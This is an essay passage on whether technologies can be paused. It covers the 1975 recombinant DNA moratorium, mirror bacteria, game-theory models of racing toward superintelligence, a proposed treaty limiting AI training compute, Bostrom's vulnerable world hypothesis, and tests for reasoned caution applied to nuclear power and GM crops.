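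The break-even calculation includes deaths from other causes during a pause, which Gan leaves out. Suppose losing control of AI would kill everyone, and AI would otherwise end death. If a year's pause cut the risk by the same proportion as in Gan's example, a 5% risk would fall to about 1.9%. That would save four times as many lives as would be lost to the delay. A 1% risk would fall by only 0.6 points, which is slightly too little to justify the pause if we count only people now alive.

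## Whether technologies can be slowed, and whether pauses end

The case for a pause, early or late, assumes that people can bring one about. If somebody will build a technology on the same day no matter what anyone else does, waiting removes none of the danger. Many people believe something close to this about technology in general, and say that whatever can be built will be built.

Bostrom stated the belief more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* and later works, and called it the technological completion conjecture. According to a reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, the conjecture is that if people don't stop scientific and technological development, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

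The conjecture sets no date, so it's compatible with a delay of ten years or a thousand. An unbuilt technology can't refute it either, because somebody may still build it. People who call superintelligence inevitable usually mean something stronger, that somebody will build it about as soon as it becomes possible. Historical evidence can count against this stronger claim.

The conjecture would matter most for a technology that kills everyone however people build it, because a delay could then only postpone those deaths. If the technology is deadly only when built badly, people can use the delay to learn how to build it well.

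### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he put the experiment off. By 1973 researchers had found a much easier way to splice DNA, which meant many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

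In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated danger. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

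About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After a pause of about seven months, they decided that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

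The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments, including any release of modified organisms into the environment. The guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, though companies generally followed them too. Some people thought the guidelines were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT that summer. It let the work go ahead early in 1977, after a panel of residents studied the question and recommended a few extra safeguards.

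In 1979 government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH loosened its rules that year and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, later regretted signing the 1974 letter because he thought the danger had been imaginary. He may have been right, but nobody had done the mouse experiments when he signed.

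The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop work they are eager to do and later resume it. But it was an unusually easy case, because only a few hundred people had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, there was no industry yet, and the pause covered only part of the field.

Critics have objected to who made the decisions and which issues were left out. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had kept biological weapons and human genetic modification off the agenda to focus the meeting on laboratory safety. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that this let the experts decide which questions the public was allowed to ask.

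Weapons now look like Asilomar's most serious omission. Soviet scientists attended, and in those same years their government was starting a secret programme to genetically engineer deadlier germs. Safety rules for university laboratories couldn't have stopped it. A moratorium among people who trust one another doesn't show that rival governments would keep one.

### Mirror life

More recently, biologists have called for restraint because they fear mirror bacteria, which no one has made yet. Many of the molecules in living cells could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of reversed molecules. Chemists can already make some proteins in the reversed form, and these might be valuable as drugs because the body breaks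 them down slowly.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in ordinary bacteria. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had worked towards a mirror cell before giving it up. Immune systems detect invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and often have to cut up their proteins before recognising them. The enzymes that do the cutting fit ordinary proteins and would hardly work on reversed ones. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant without setting off much of a defence. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it, so it could spread through soil and water.

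The weakest step in the argument is whether a mirror-image bacterium could find enough food. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, so it might grow too slowly to matter. But some nutrients have no handedness, and someone could engineer the cell to live on ordinary sugar. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism. The warning meets the standard of explaining how the harm would reach everyone and why people couldn't stop it, even though every step is inferred from ordinary bacteria.

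The 38 scientists thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence appeared that it would be safe. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

Scientists discussed the warning at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, then at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Few people defend making the cell, but people disagree about how far short of it research should stop. Much of the argument concerns a mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. At the end of 2025 there was no treaty, so restraint depended on scientists'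 own opinions and on what funders would pay for.

That may be enough for now, because the drugs need only the molecules and hardly anyone would gain from the whole cell. People will find it much harder to give up a technology whose dangerous form is also the profitable one.

### The wider record of restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has found a surprisingly varied set of cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. Some involved technologies that promised a strategic advantage and seemed almost inevitable at the time. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Sweden had the knowledge and industry to build a bomb but gave up the idea in the 1960s.

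Worries about safety or ethics have also slowed valuable civilian technologies. Grace lists about ten, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops and geoengineering. Human cloning and the genetic alteration of babies may be the strongest examples. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided both without any explicit agreement, even though a government might hope to use them to make its population more competitive. When a scientist in China altered the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

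The economic pressure to build technologies may also be weaker than people suppose. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If a discovery that valuable could go undeveloped for eleven years when nobody was holding it back, it's hard to believe that every profitable technology arrives as soon as it can.

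Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has happened. An abandoned technology leaves no product and often few records, particularly if it was a secret military project. Later generations may not know that anyone considered it, or may assume it was dropped because it didn't work.

A historian looking for restraint could also make the opposite error and count the many projects that governments dropped because they cost too much or because something better came along. Maas concludes only that the record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraining future technologies, which seems about right.

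Most successful efforts to slow a technology have only delayed it or partly limited it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, for example. Restraint can also give away a secret. In 1940, physicists in America agreed, at Leo Szilard's urging, to withhold their papers on nuclear fission so that Germany wouldn't learn from them. This probably helped mislead the Germans about which materials a reactor needed. But a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

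### When rivals race

The usual objection to slowing AI is that a rival would carry on and win. Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each own things worth 10 units and decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, the AI destroys everything with probability *p*, and both players lose 10. Averaging over the two possibilities gives these payoffs.

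| Who builds | Payoff to a builder | Payoff to a player who doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 0 |
| One player | 9 − 20*p* | −10 |
| Both | −1 − 10*p* | |

The player who stays out while the other builds always loses 10, either to the rival or to the disaster.

If your rival isn't going to build, you gain by building only when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, that is, when *p* is below 0.45. If your rival is going to build, you do better to build too when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, that is, when *p* is below 0.9. So when the risk is below 45%, each player builds regardless of what the other does, and when it is above 90%, neither builds. Between 45% and 90%, each player does better by building if the other builds and holding off if the other holds off.

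Grace considers the case where *p* is 50%. A lone builder then expects to lose 1 unit, two builders expect to lose 6 each, and two players who both hold back lose nothing. Neither player has a reason to break a mutual pause, but each would join a race that had already begun. The choice therefore depends on how confident each player is that the other will hold back. When *p* is 50%, a player should hold back only if at least 80% sure that the rival will too. When *p* is 70%, being 29% sure is enough.

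Even when the risk is below 45%, both players would be better off if neither built. At a risk of 10%, each would lose 2 units in a race and nothing in a mutual pause, but a player who secretly broke the pause would gain 7, so they need an enforceable agreement. Above 45%, they mainly need to reassure each other.

The numbers are invented, as Grace says, and the result depends heavily on them. Her game treats losing to a rival as just as bad as extinction. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. The upper limit doesn't move because the game assumes a second builder adds no danger. That seems wrong, since two competitors are likely to take less care than one. If one builder creates a 10% risk and extinction is a loss of 100 units, a player should stay out whenever joining would raise the risk above 18%,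 even if the rival is already building.

Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is spending everything on speed, and its victory would be somewhat worse than yours. In the model, your best choice is still to put everything into safety and accept that you will lose, because your work makes the likely winner half safe. She calls these models flawed, and a rival might ignore your research, but the models do show that a rival's decision to race isn't enough to prove that you should race too.

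*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, each state either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing makes the state's own AI perfectly safe but delays it. A safe victory is worth 1. The important quantity is *C*, how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe victory would be.

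If the states are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas give three zones like those in Grace's game. In one setting, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Both states then race when *C* is below about 1.6, both pause when it is above about 8.9, and in between each does best to copy the other. If racing is less decisive, so that the racer wins only 68% of the time, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is far ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader can risk pausing but the laggard may race because it has no other chance of winning.

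In this model, when both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, so each keeps an even chance of winning and nobody gives up the benefits. Under a real moratorium, nobody would have superintelligence. If both states got nothing from a pause, and a state that broke it was certain to win the race, keeping the pause would make sense only when *C* was above about 5.7. For most citizens, a loss of control that killed everyone would be far worse than that. But governments act on their own estimate of *C*, and their leaders may put more value on national power.

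Roussel and colleagues think that estimate is rising. They point to open letters signed by leading researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the new government institutes for AI safety. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so the signatures are weak evidence that any of these countries would give up a lead.

### What an agreement on superintelligence would require

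In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country.

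The treaty would limit how many calculations anyone may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10²² would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the treaty would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

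Inspectors could check compliance because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If a country defied the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work.

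The hardest part of the treaty is its ban on some research. Each year, better methods reduce the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, in a little over four years someone could use fewer than 10²² calculations, without any monitoring, to make a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Eventually a home computer would be enough. So Scher and colleagues would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using ordinary intelligence work. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

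Some people object that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so someone might leap ahead with enormous computing power when it ended. A treaty that tracks every chip would at least let governments see how much computing power existed and allow its use gradually. They could do much less about a sudden improvement in algorithms. The transformer, a neural network design, is thought to have brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

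Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with greater openness and other steps that would help countries trust one another. Nuclear arms control also developed in stages. But delay is risky here too, because chips spread and secret facilities may multiply while governments get used to the idea.

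The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, has a milder plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly and in the open, so that the final stage took perhaps a decade instead of a year. AI companies would publish nearly everything except the finished models. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios that it's worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

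The slower plan keeps more of the benefits and requires less of governments. But increasingly capable systems would exist throughout, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. In Gan's model, a general slowdown raises the danger if researchers learn nothing, so the plan depends on safety research going well even more than a complete halt does.

Grace points out that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do. She also thinks that much of the coordination could happen without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and no inspectors are needed to prevent it, because people know that it would do them no good. If everyone came to believe that superintelligence would kill its makers, restraint would be nearly as easy. But the makers disagree about the danger, and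 a treaty has to bind those who think they can manage it.

### Liberty and the vulnerable world

Enforcing a ban requires finding out who is breaking it, which worries even people with no special love of technology. Bostrom took this idea further than most in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

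Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard might have guessed the method first, but other physicists would soon have found it. Even if governments had closed the physics departments or confiscated the glass, cities would still have burned, because among millions of people a few would have wanted to burn them.

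Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade, so the threshold is well short of extinction.

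Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, as the general remedy if some technology makes weapons of mass destruction easy to build. In its example, every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Bostrom treats the danger as one consideration in favour of such powers and accepts that there are others against them, though critics often write as if he were recommending the surveillance. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

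People who defend what they call Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and the technological progress they think it produces, have two replies. The first is that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes, and faster invention brings the antidote sooner. A society can respond to a plague with vaccines and masks as well as with policing. Suppose the antidote comes ten inventions after the danger, and the world runs a 1% risk of disaster each year until then. The total risk is nearly 10% at one invention a year and about 5% at two.

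The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people survive their first encounter with the danger and that an antidote is available as soon as it is invented. A vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it and doctors have given it, but a germ can start an outbreak by escaping once. Faster invention also brings the next danger sooner. The reply is reasonable for computer viruses but poor for a superintelligence that could prevent anyone from building an antidote to it.

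The second reply is much stronger. A world government able to watch everyone would itself be one of the greatest dangers people have faced. States have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens. A state charged with preventing every dangerous invention would have an excuse to crush dissent and would probably want the most dangerous weapons for itself, and its citizens would have no rival state to flee to. A government with the power to prevent a disaster may also fail to use it well. Most governments could tax pollution properly, but many subsidise it. If such a state froze technology permanently and couldn't be removed, that could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

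Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that at a New York conference in November 2026, Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein shapes. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

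How accurate Hodak's description is depends on how many people could break the rule. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, inspectors can watch the buildings. That is closer to inspecting nuclear plants than to putting a camera on everyone, though it would still seriously intrude on the tens of thousands of researchers whose work governments would monitor. If better methods make dangerous training possible on a home computer, Hodak's description becomes accurate, and the choice would then be between something like the tags and taking the risk. People who care about liberty therefore have a reason to prefer limits on data centres now to limits on everybody later, but they could also fairly suspect that the first limits would grow into the second.

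Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, and suggest shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and as few as one to ten people could control it. The comparison is fair if superintelligence would obey its owners. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to make it obey, so the argument should carry more weight with critics who are confident about safety than with people who share their doubt.

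### Whether temporary limits become permanent

Pauses can end, though enthusiasts for progress fear that they never would. The best evidence is the pause in recombinant DNA research, which was later lifted. In 2014 the American government also stopped funding experiments that might make certain viruses, including influenza, more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 under a new system of review. A pause can even end too abruptly. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and within two months had set off the largest human-made explosion ever.

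Other pauses have lasted for decades. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests, and successive presidents kept it going for more than thirty years. In its annual spending bill in 1996, Congress included a one-year ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since. Grace gives a worse example. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody can say how many of them a vaccine would have saved, since none had reached the market even two decades after the ban ended.

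The pauses that ended did so because powerful people wanted them to end and research could show whether the fear was justified. In 1975 biologists were eager to resume their work, and the mouse experiments gave NIH a reason to relax. By contrast, few voters had heard of strep A vaccines, so there was little public pressure to resume work on them. By this standard, a pause on superintelligence is more likely to end too early than to last forever, because some of the richest companies in the world would be pressing to end it. Unlike in the biologists' case, though, nobody knows what experiment would show a superintelligence to be safe, which makes a permanent pause more likely.

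A small chance of permanence can matter a great deal to someone who takes the impersonal view. Suppose that a pause lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, and that a permanent ban on superintelligence would halve the value of humanity's future. The pause is worth having if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 4%. The loss from banning one technology would probably be less than half, since people could still cure diseases and grow richer by other means, and later generations could repeal the ban, though less easily if its inspectors had become a world police force.

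Governments can specify in the agreement how the pause will end. The AI Futures Project names a year, which gives everyone a date to plan for, but superintelligence may be no safer in 2040 than before. Scher and colleagues prefer conditions, such as a research field that has solved problems of this kind for years and a consensus among experts that its methods work. Conditions track the danger more closely, but a determined minority could deny indefinitely that experts had reached a consensus. A government could combine the two by letting the limits lapse after a few years unless an independent body publishes its reasons for renewing them. The embryo ban shows that renewal can become a habit, so that body would also have to say beforehand what evidence would persuade it to let the limits lapse. The inspectors' powers should expire with the limits, because otherwise the surveillance could continue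 after the pause ends.

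## How to tell considered caution from unreasoned resistance

When people say in advance what would end a restriction, it's easier to believe that they want it out of caution and not hostility. The arguments about danger, evidence and delay suggest five other signs of the same kind. No writer discussed so far has proposed them as a set, and nearly every position would dispute at least one of them. Someone who wants to restrict a technology for considered reasons should be able to pass six tests:

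1. They can explain how the technology would do the harm.
2. They want a restriction no wider than that explanation supports.
3. They can say what the delay would cost, and who would bear the cost.
4. They can name a condition under which the restriction would end.
5. They would change their minds if the evidence changed.
6. They hold comparable technologies to the same standard.

The tests measure how well someone has reasoned, so a person can pass them all and still be wrong about the facts. They also apply to harms far smaller than extinction. For example, the framework knitters of 1812 announced which frames they would break and why, and they could have passed several of the tests.

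### Who would dispute the tests

Lyons would reject the demand for an explanation because he thinks the worst effects of a powerful technology are usually unforeseen. Some harms will be missed, but the mere possibility of them is no basis for choosing which inventions to restrict. That possibility better supports Wildavsky's advice to start small.

Glendinning and other neo-Luddites would object to narrow restrictions, since they blame a whole system of technology rather than its separate products. A restriction sometimes has to cover more than the dangerous act. For example, a city that wants to keep fireworks out of private gardens may need to stop shops from selling them. Each extension is reasonable if the restriction would fail without it, which is roughly how Scher and colleagues defend their ban on some AI research.

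People can count the harm a delay would cause without letting it decide whether to delay. Jonas could call that harm irrelevant, because he held that people must never gamble with humanity. But even someone who would delay a medicine to prevent extinction can work out how many patients would die waiting, and she may then look for a pause that spares them.

People on both sides would dispute the need for an end condition. Someone who thinks human cloning is wrong in itself sees no reason for a ban ever to end. That can be a thoughtful position, and failing this test may show only that the objection isn't about risk. Believers in the presumption for progress might object that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. It might, but the test only requires a condition that people could observe being met. "When the modified bacteria have repeatedly failed to survive outside the laboratory"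 passes, but "when humanity is wise enough" doesn't, because nobody could tell when that had happened.

The evidence that should change someone's mind depends on what they fear. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe needn't be reassured by ten years without one, but should be reassured if an experiment shows that a step in their explanation is false. Jonas would partly resist even this, because he gave bad forecasts priority over good ones.

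Traditionalists would argue that old and new technologies shouldn't be treated equally, because the old ones have proved themselves. Long use is good evidence about harms that happen often, so it's a fair reason to worry less about an old technology, but it doesn't justify ignoring harm that the technology is plainly doing.

### Reasons and motives

A self-interested person can give a good reason, so motive isn't a seventh test. A coal company might warn that a reactor's cooling pumps would fail in an earthquake. If engineers can examine the pumps, it doesn't matter who gave the warning.

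The motive behind a warning matters when nobody can check the claim. Suppose one reactor design in ten has a hidden fault, and an engineer who has seen secret test results warns of one. If she would warn about 90% of faulty designs and 10% of sound ones, her warning raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 50%. If a competitor would warn about 90% of faulty designs and 80% of sound ones, his warning raises it only to about 11%. His warning is nearly worthless, but it isn't evidence that the design is sound. If he published the test results and others could repeat the tests, the results would be as strong evidence as if she had published them.

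Someone may oppose nuclear power at first because radiation frightens her, and later find a good argument against it. Her fear is a reason to check that she hasn't accepted the argument too easily, but it can't show that the argument is bad.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power have two quite different fears about safety: that reactors will have accidents and that they will help countries build bombs.

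The danger of reactor accidents easily passes the test of explanation. A reactor that loses its cooling can melt and release radioactive material, as happened at Fukushima in 2011. But the harm is bounded, and people would still need electricity without the reactor. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas kills about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and the deaths from the evacuation at Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 10 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 250 people a year, compared with an average of less than one from the reactor.

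The number of deaths from Chernobyl is disputed, because most would be from cancers that doctors can't distinguish from other cancers, but the dispute hardly affects the comparison. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in total. Even if Chernobyl eventually killed 60,000 people, far more than the official estimates, that would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still well below the rate for gas.

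Germany decided after Fukushima to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in April 2023. That year it still got about a quarter of its electricity from coal. If the aim was to save lives, it should have closed its coal plants first. Someone who fears reactors but accepts coal isn't applying the same standard to both.

The comparison depends on what replaces the reactor, though. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear, so the death rates are no argument against a campaigner who can replace a reactor with wind turbines, or against someone who opposes new reactors because they cost too much or take too long to build.

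The danger from nuclear weapons is harder to put a limit on. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and used fuel contains plutonium. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A nuclear war could kill far more people than any reactor accident, so opponents of nuclear power can make something close to the extinction argument when they object to the spread of weapons.

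That argument supports strict limits on enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, especially in countries that don't have the bomb. It gives much less support for closing ordinary nuclear power stations. Germany closed its nuclear power stations but kept a uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, which is under international inspection. Power stations can also use up bomb material as fuel. For nearly twenty years, until 2013, American reactors ran partly on uranium from Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

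### Modified crops and the argument from ruin

Many environmental campaigners oppose both nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare and extreme events, thinks the crops are much more dangerous. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the crops, unlike nuclear accidents, threaten irreversible ruin across the whole system.

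They aren't opposed to progress, which they say has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small. They want the precautionary principle to apply only when harm could spread everywhere and never be undone, so they exempt vaccines. They would judge small-scale nuclear power by its ordinary risks and benefits, because scientists have studied its dangers and an accident does local harm, but they would worry about an unseen danger at very large scale.

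Part of their case is about repetition. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total risk is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 10,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That is true only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink fast enough to keep the total low. The total risk from twenty attempts would be only about 0.2%. If each attempt were half as risky as the one before, the total would never exceed one in 5,000, however many attempts people made.

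Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But humanity won't last for ever anyway, so the loss would be finite, though enormous. Treating the harm as infinite also brings back Manson's objection, since a ban carries some tiny chance of ruin too. They avoid this by setting aside risks that are practically zero, such as the risk that scratching your nose will somehow end life on Earth. They therefore have to show that the risk from modified crops is larger than that.

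They think so because the crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can recall the new genes. People also eat the crops in enormous quantities. In 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified. Farmers often plant a single crop over a vast area, where one weakness can ruin the whole harvest, as happened with potato disease in the 1840s. Traditional breeders made small changes locally, and the failures died out, but an engineer can move a gene from a fish to a tomato without generations of natural selection to weed out mistakes.

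Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, replies that this ignores biology. A modified crop could starve humanity only if it replaced other crops around the world and a disease then destroyed it everywhere. No crop variety grows well everywhere, because plants need to suit the local temperature, soil and day length, and that takes far more genes than scientists have ever seen move between crops. Few if any diseases thrive everywhere either. The group adds that an ordinary crop could cause the same disaster just as easily.

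The lab goes too far in saying that widespread crop failures from disease ended decades ago, since future diseases may be worse. But its comparison with ordinary crops is a strong objection. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared a weakness that conventional breeding had introduced. Farmers switched to other seed and recovered. The danger came from planting the same thing everywhere. A limit on how much land any one variety may cover would address that danger, however breeders produced the variety.

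When critics tell them to leave biology to biologists, Taleb and colleagues reply that to understand the odds at roulette, you ask an expert on probability, not the carpenter who made the wheel. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, quotes this reply with approval (Gelman 2015). It's a good reply about the effects of taking a small risk again and again. But a mathematician can't tell from probability theory whether this particular wheel has a slot that kills everyone, and for that we need someone who knows how the wheel is made.

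The biological evidence doesn't support treating genetically modified crops as a separate class. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* quotes the European Union's conclusion, from more than 130 research projects over 25 years, that modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventional breeding. Taleb and colleagues are right that 25 years without disaster can't rule out a very rare one, but they need a reason to think it is more likely with modified crops than with others.

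Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argues that modified crops share no feature that could make them all dangerous, since one may resist pests and another may contain more vitamins. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues say on their project's web page that they mean only transgenic organisms, those with genes transferred from elsewhere, which they consider a distinct class of risk. This category is narrower but still includes crops with very different effects. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik, a risk consultant, says that none of the studies Taleb's group cites points to ruin. The Genetic Literacy Project promotes biotechnology, but anyone can check Ropeik's claim by reading the studies.

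European law also has difficulty treating similar risks equally. Aerni (2019), in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle*, points out that it regulates genetic engineering more strictly than mutagenesis, in which breeders damage a plant's DNA with radiation or chemicals and keep any useful results. Many scientists consider mutagenesis the less predictable method. If genetically engineered crops are dangerous because they haven't gone through long natural selection, then so are crops bred by mutagenesis.

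The case for precaution still has some merit. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* defends regulating these crops because waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting too long. That is a good reason to test a crop for allergens and for effects on insects and wild plants before farmers grow it. A farmer who objects to a seed company's patents may also have a good argument, even if the food is safe.

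Taleb and colleagues also discuss the harm that delay could do. They dismiss the claim that modified crops will prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They point out that the United States was turning more than 40% of its maize into fuel, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. They also mention adding vitamin A to ordinary food as an alternative to golden rice for children who lack the vitamin. These suggestions are reasonable, but they leave open how many children would go blind if the rice were delayed and nobody adopted the alternatives.

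Their argument has the same form as the extinction argument, but it fails because a gene that escaped from maize could spread only to plants that breed with maize, and people would still have wheat, rice and potatoes. Even losing all the world's maize would cause a terrible famine but leave survivors who could plant other crops. The fear of mirror bacteria is better founded, because the harm wouldn't stop at one kind of plant.

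### Opposition that ignores consequences

Most people who oppose modified food have never read Taleb, and some say that no evidence would change their view. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott et al. (2016) surveyed 859 American adults chosen to match the population in age, sex and income. Of the 803 who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetically modifying plants and animals. Scott et al. called 71% of these opponents absolutists because they agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

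The absolutists also felt more disgust at stories of people eating modified food, rating it 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. In a pilot study of 355 online workers, 35% of those asked before seeing ten arguments for modified food gave absolutist answers, compared with 29% of those asked afterward. Scott et al. treat this as a sign that arguments don't reliably help, since chance could explain the difference. But the study was too small to rule out that the arguments reduced absolutism by ten points or more.

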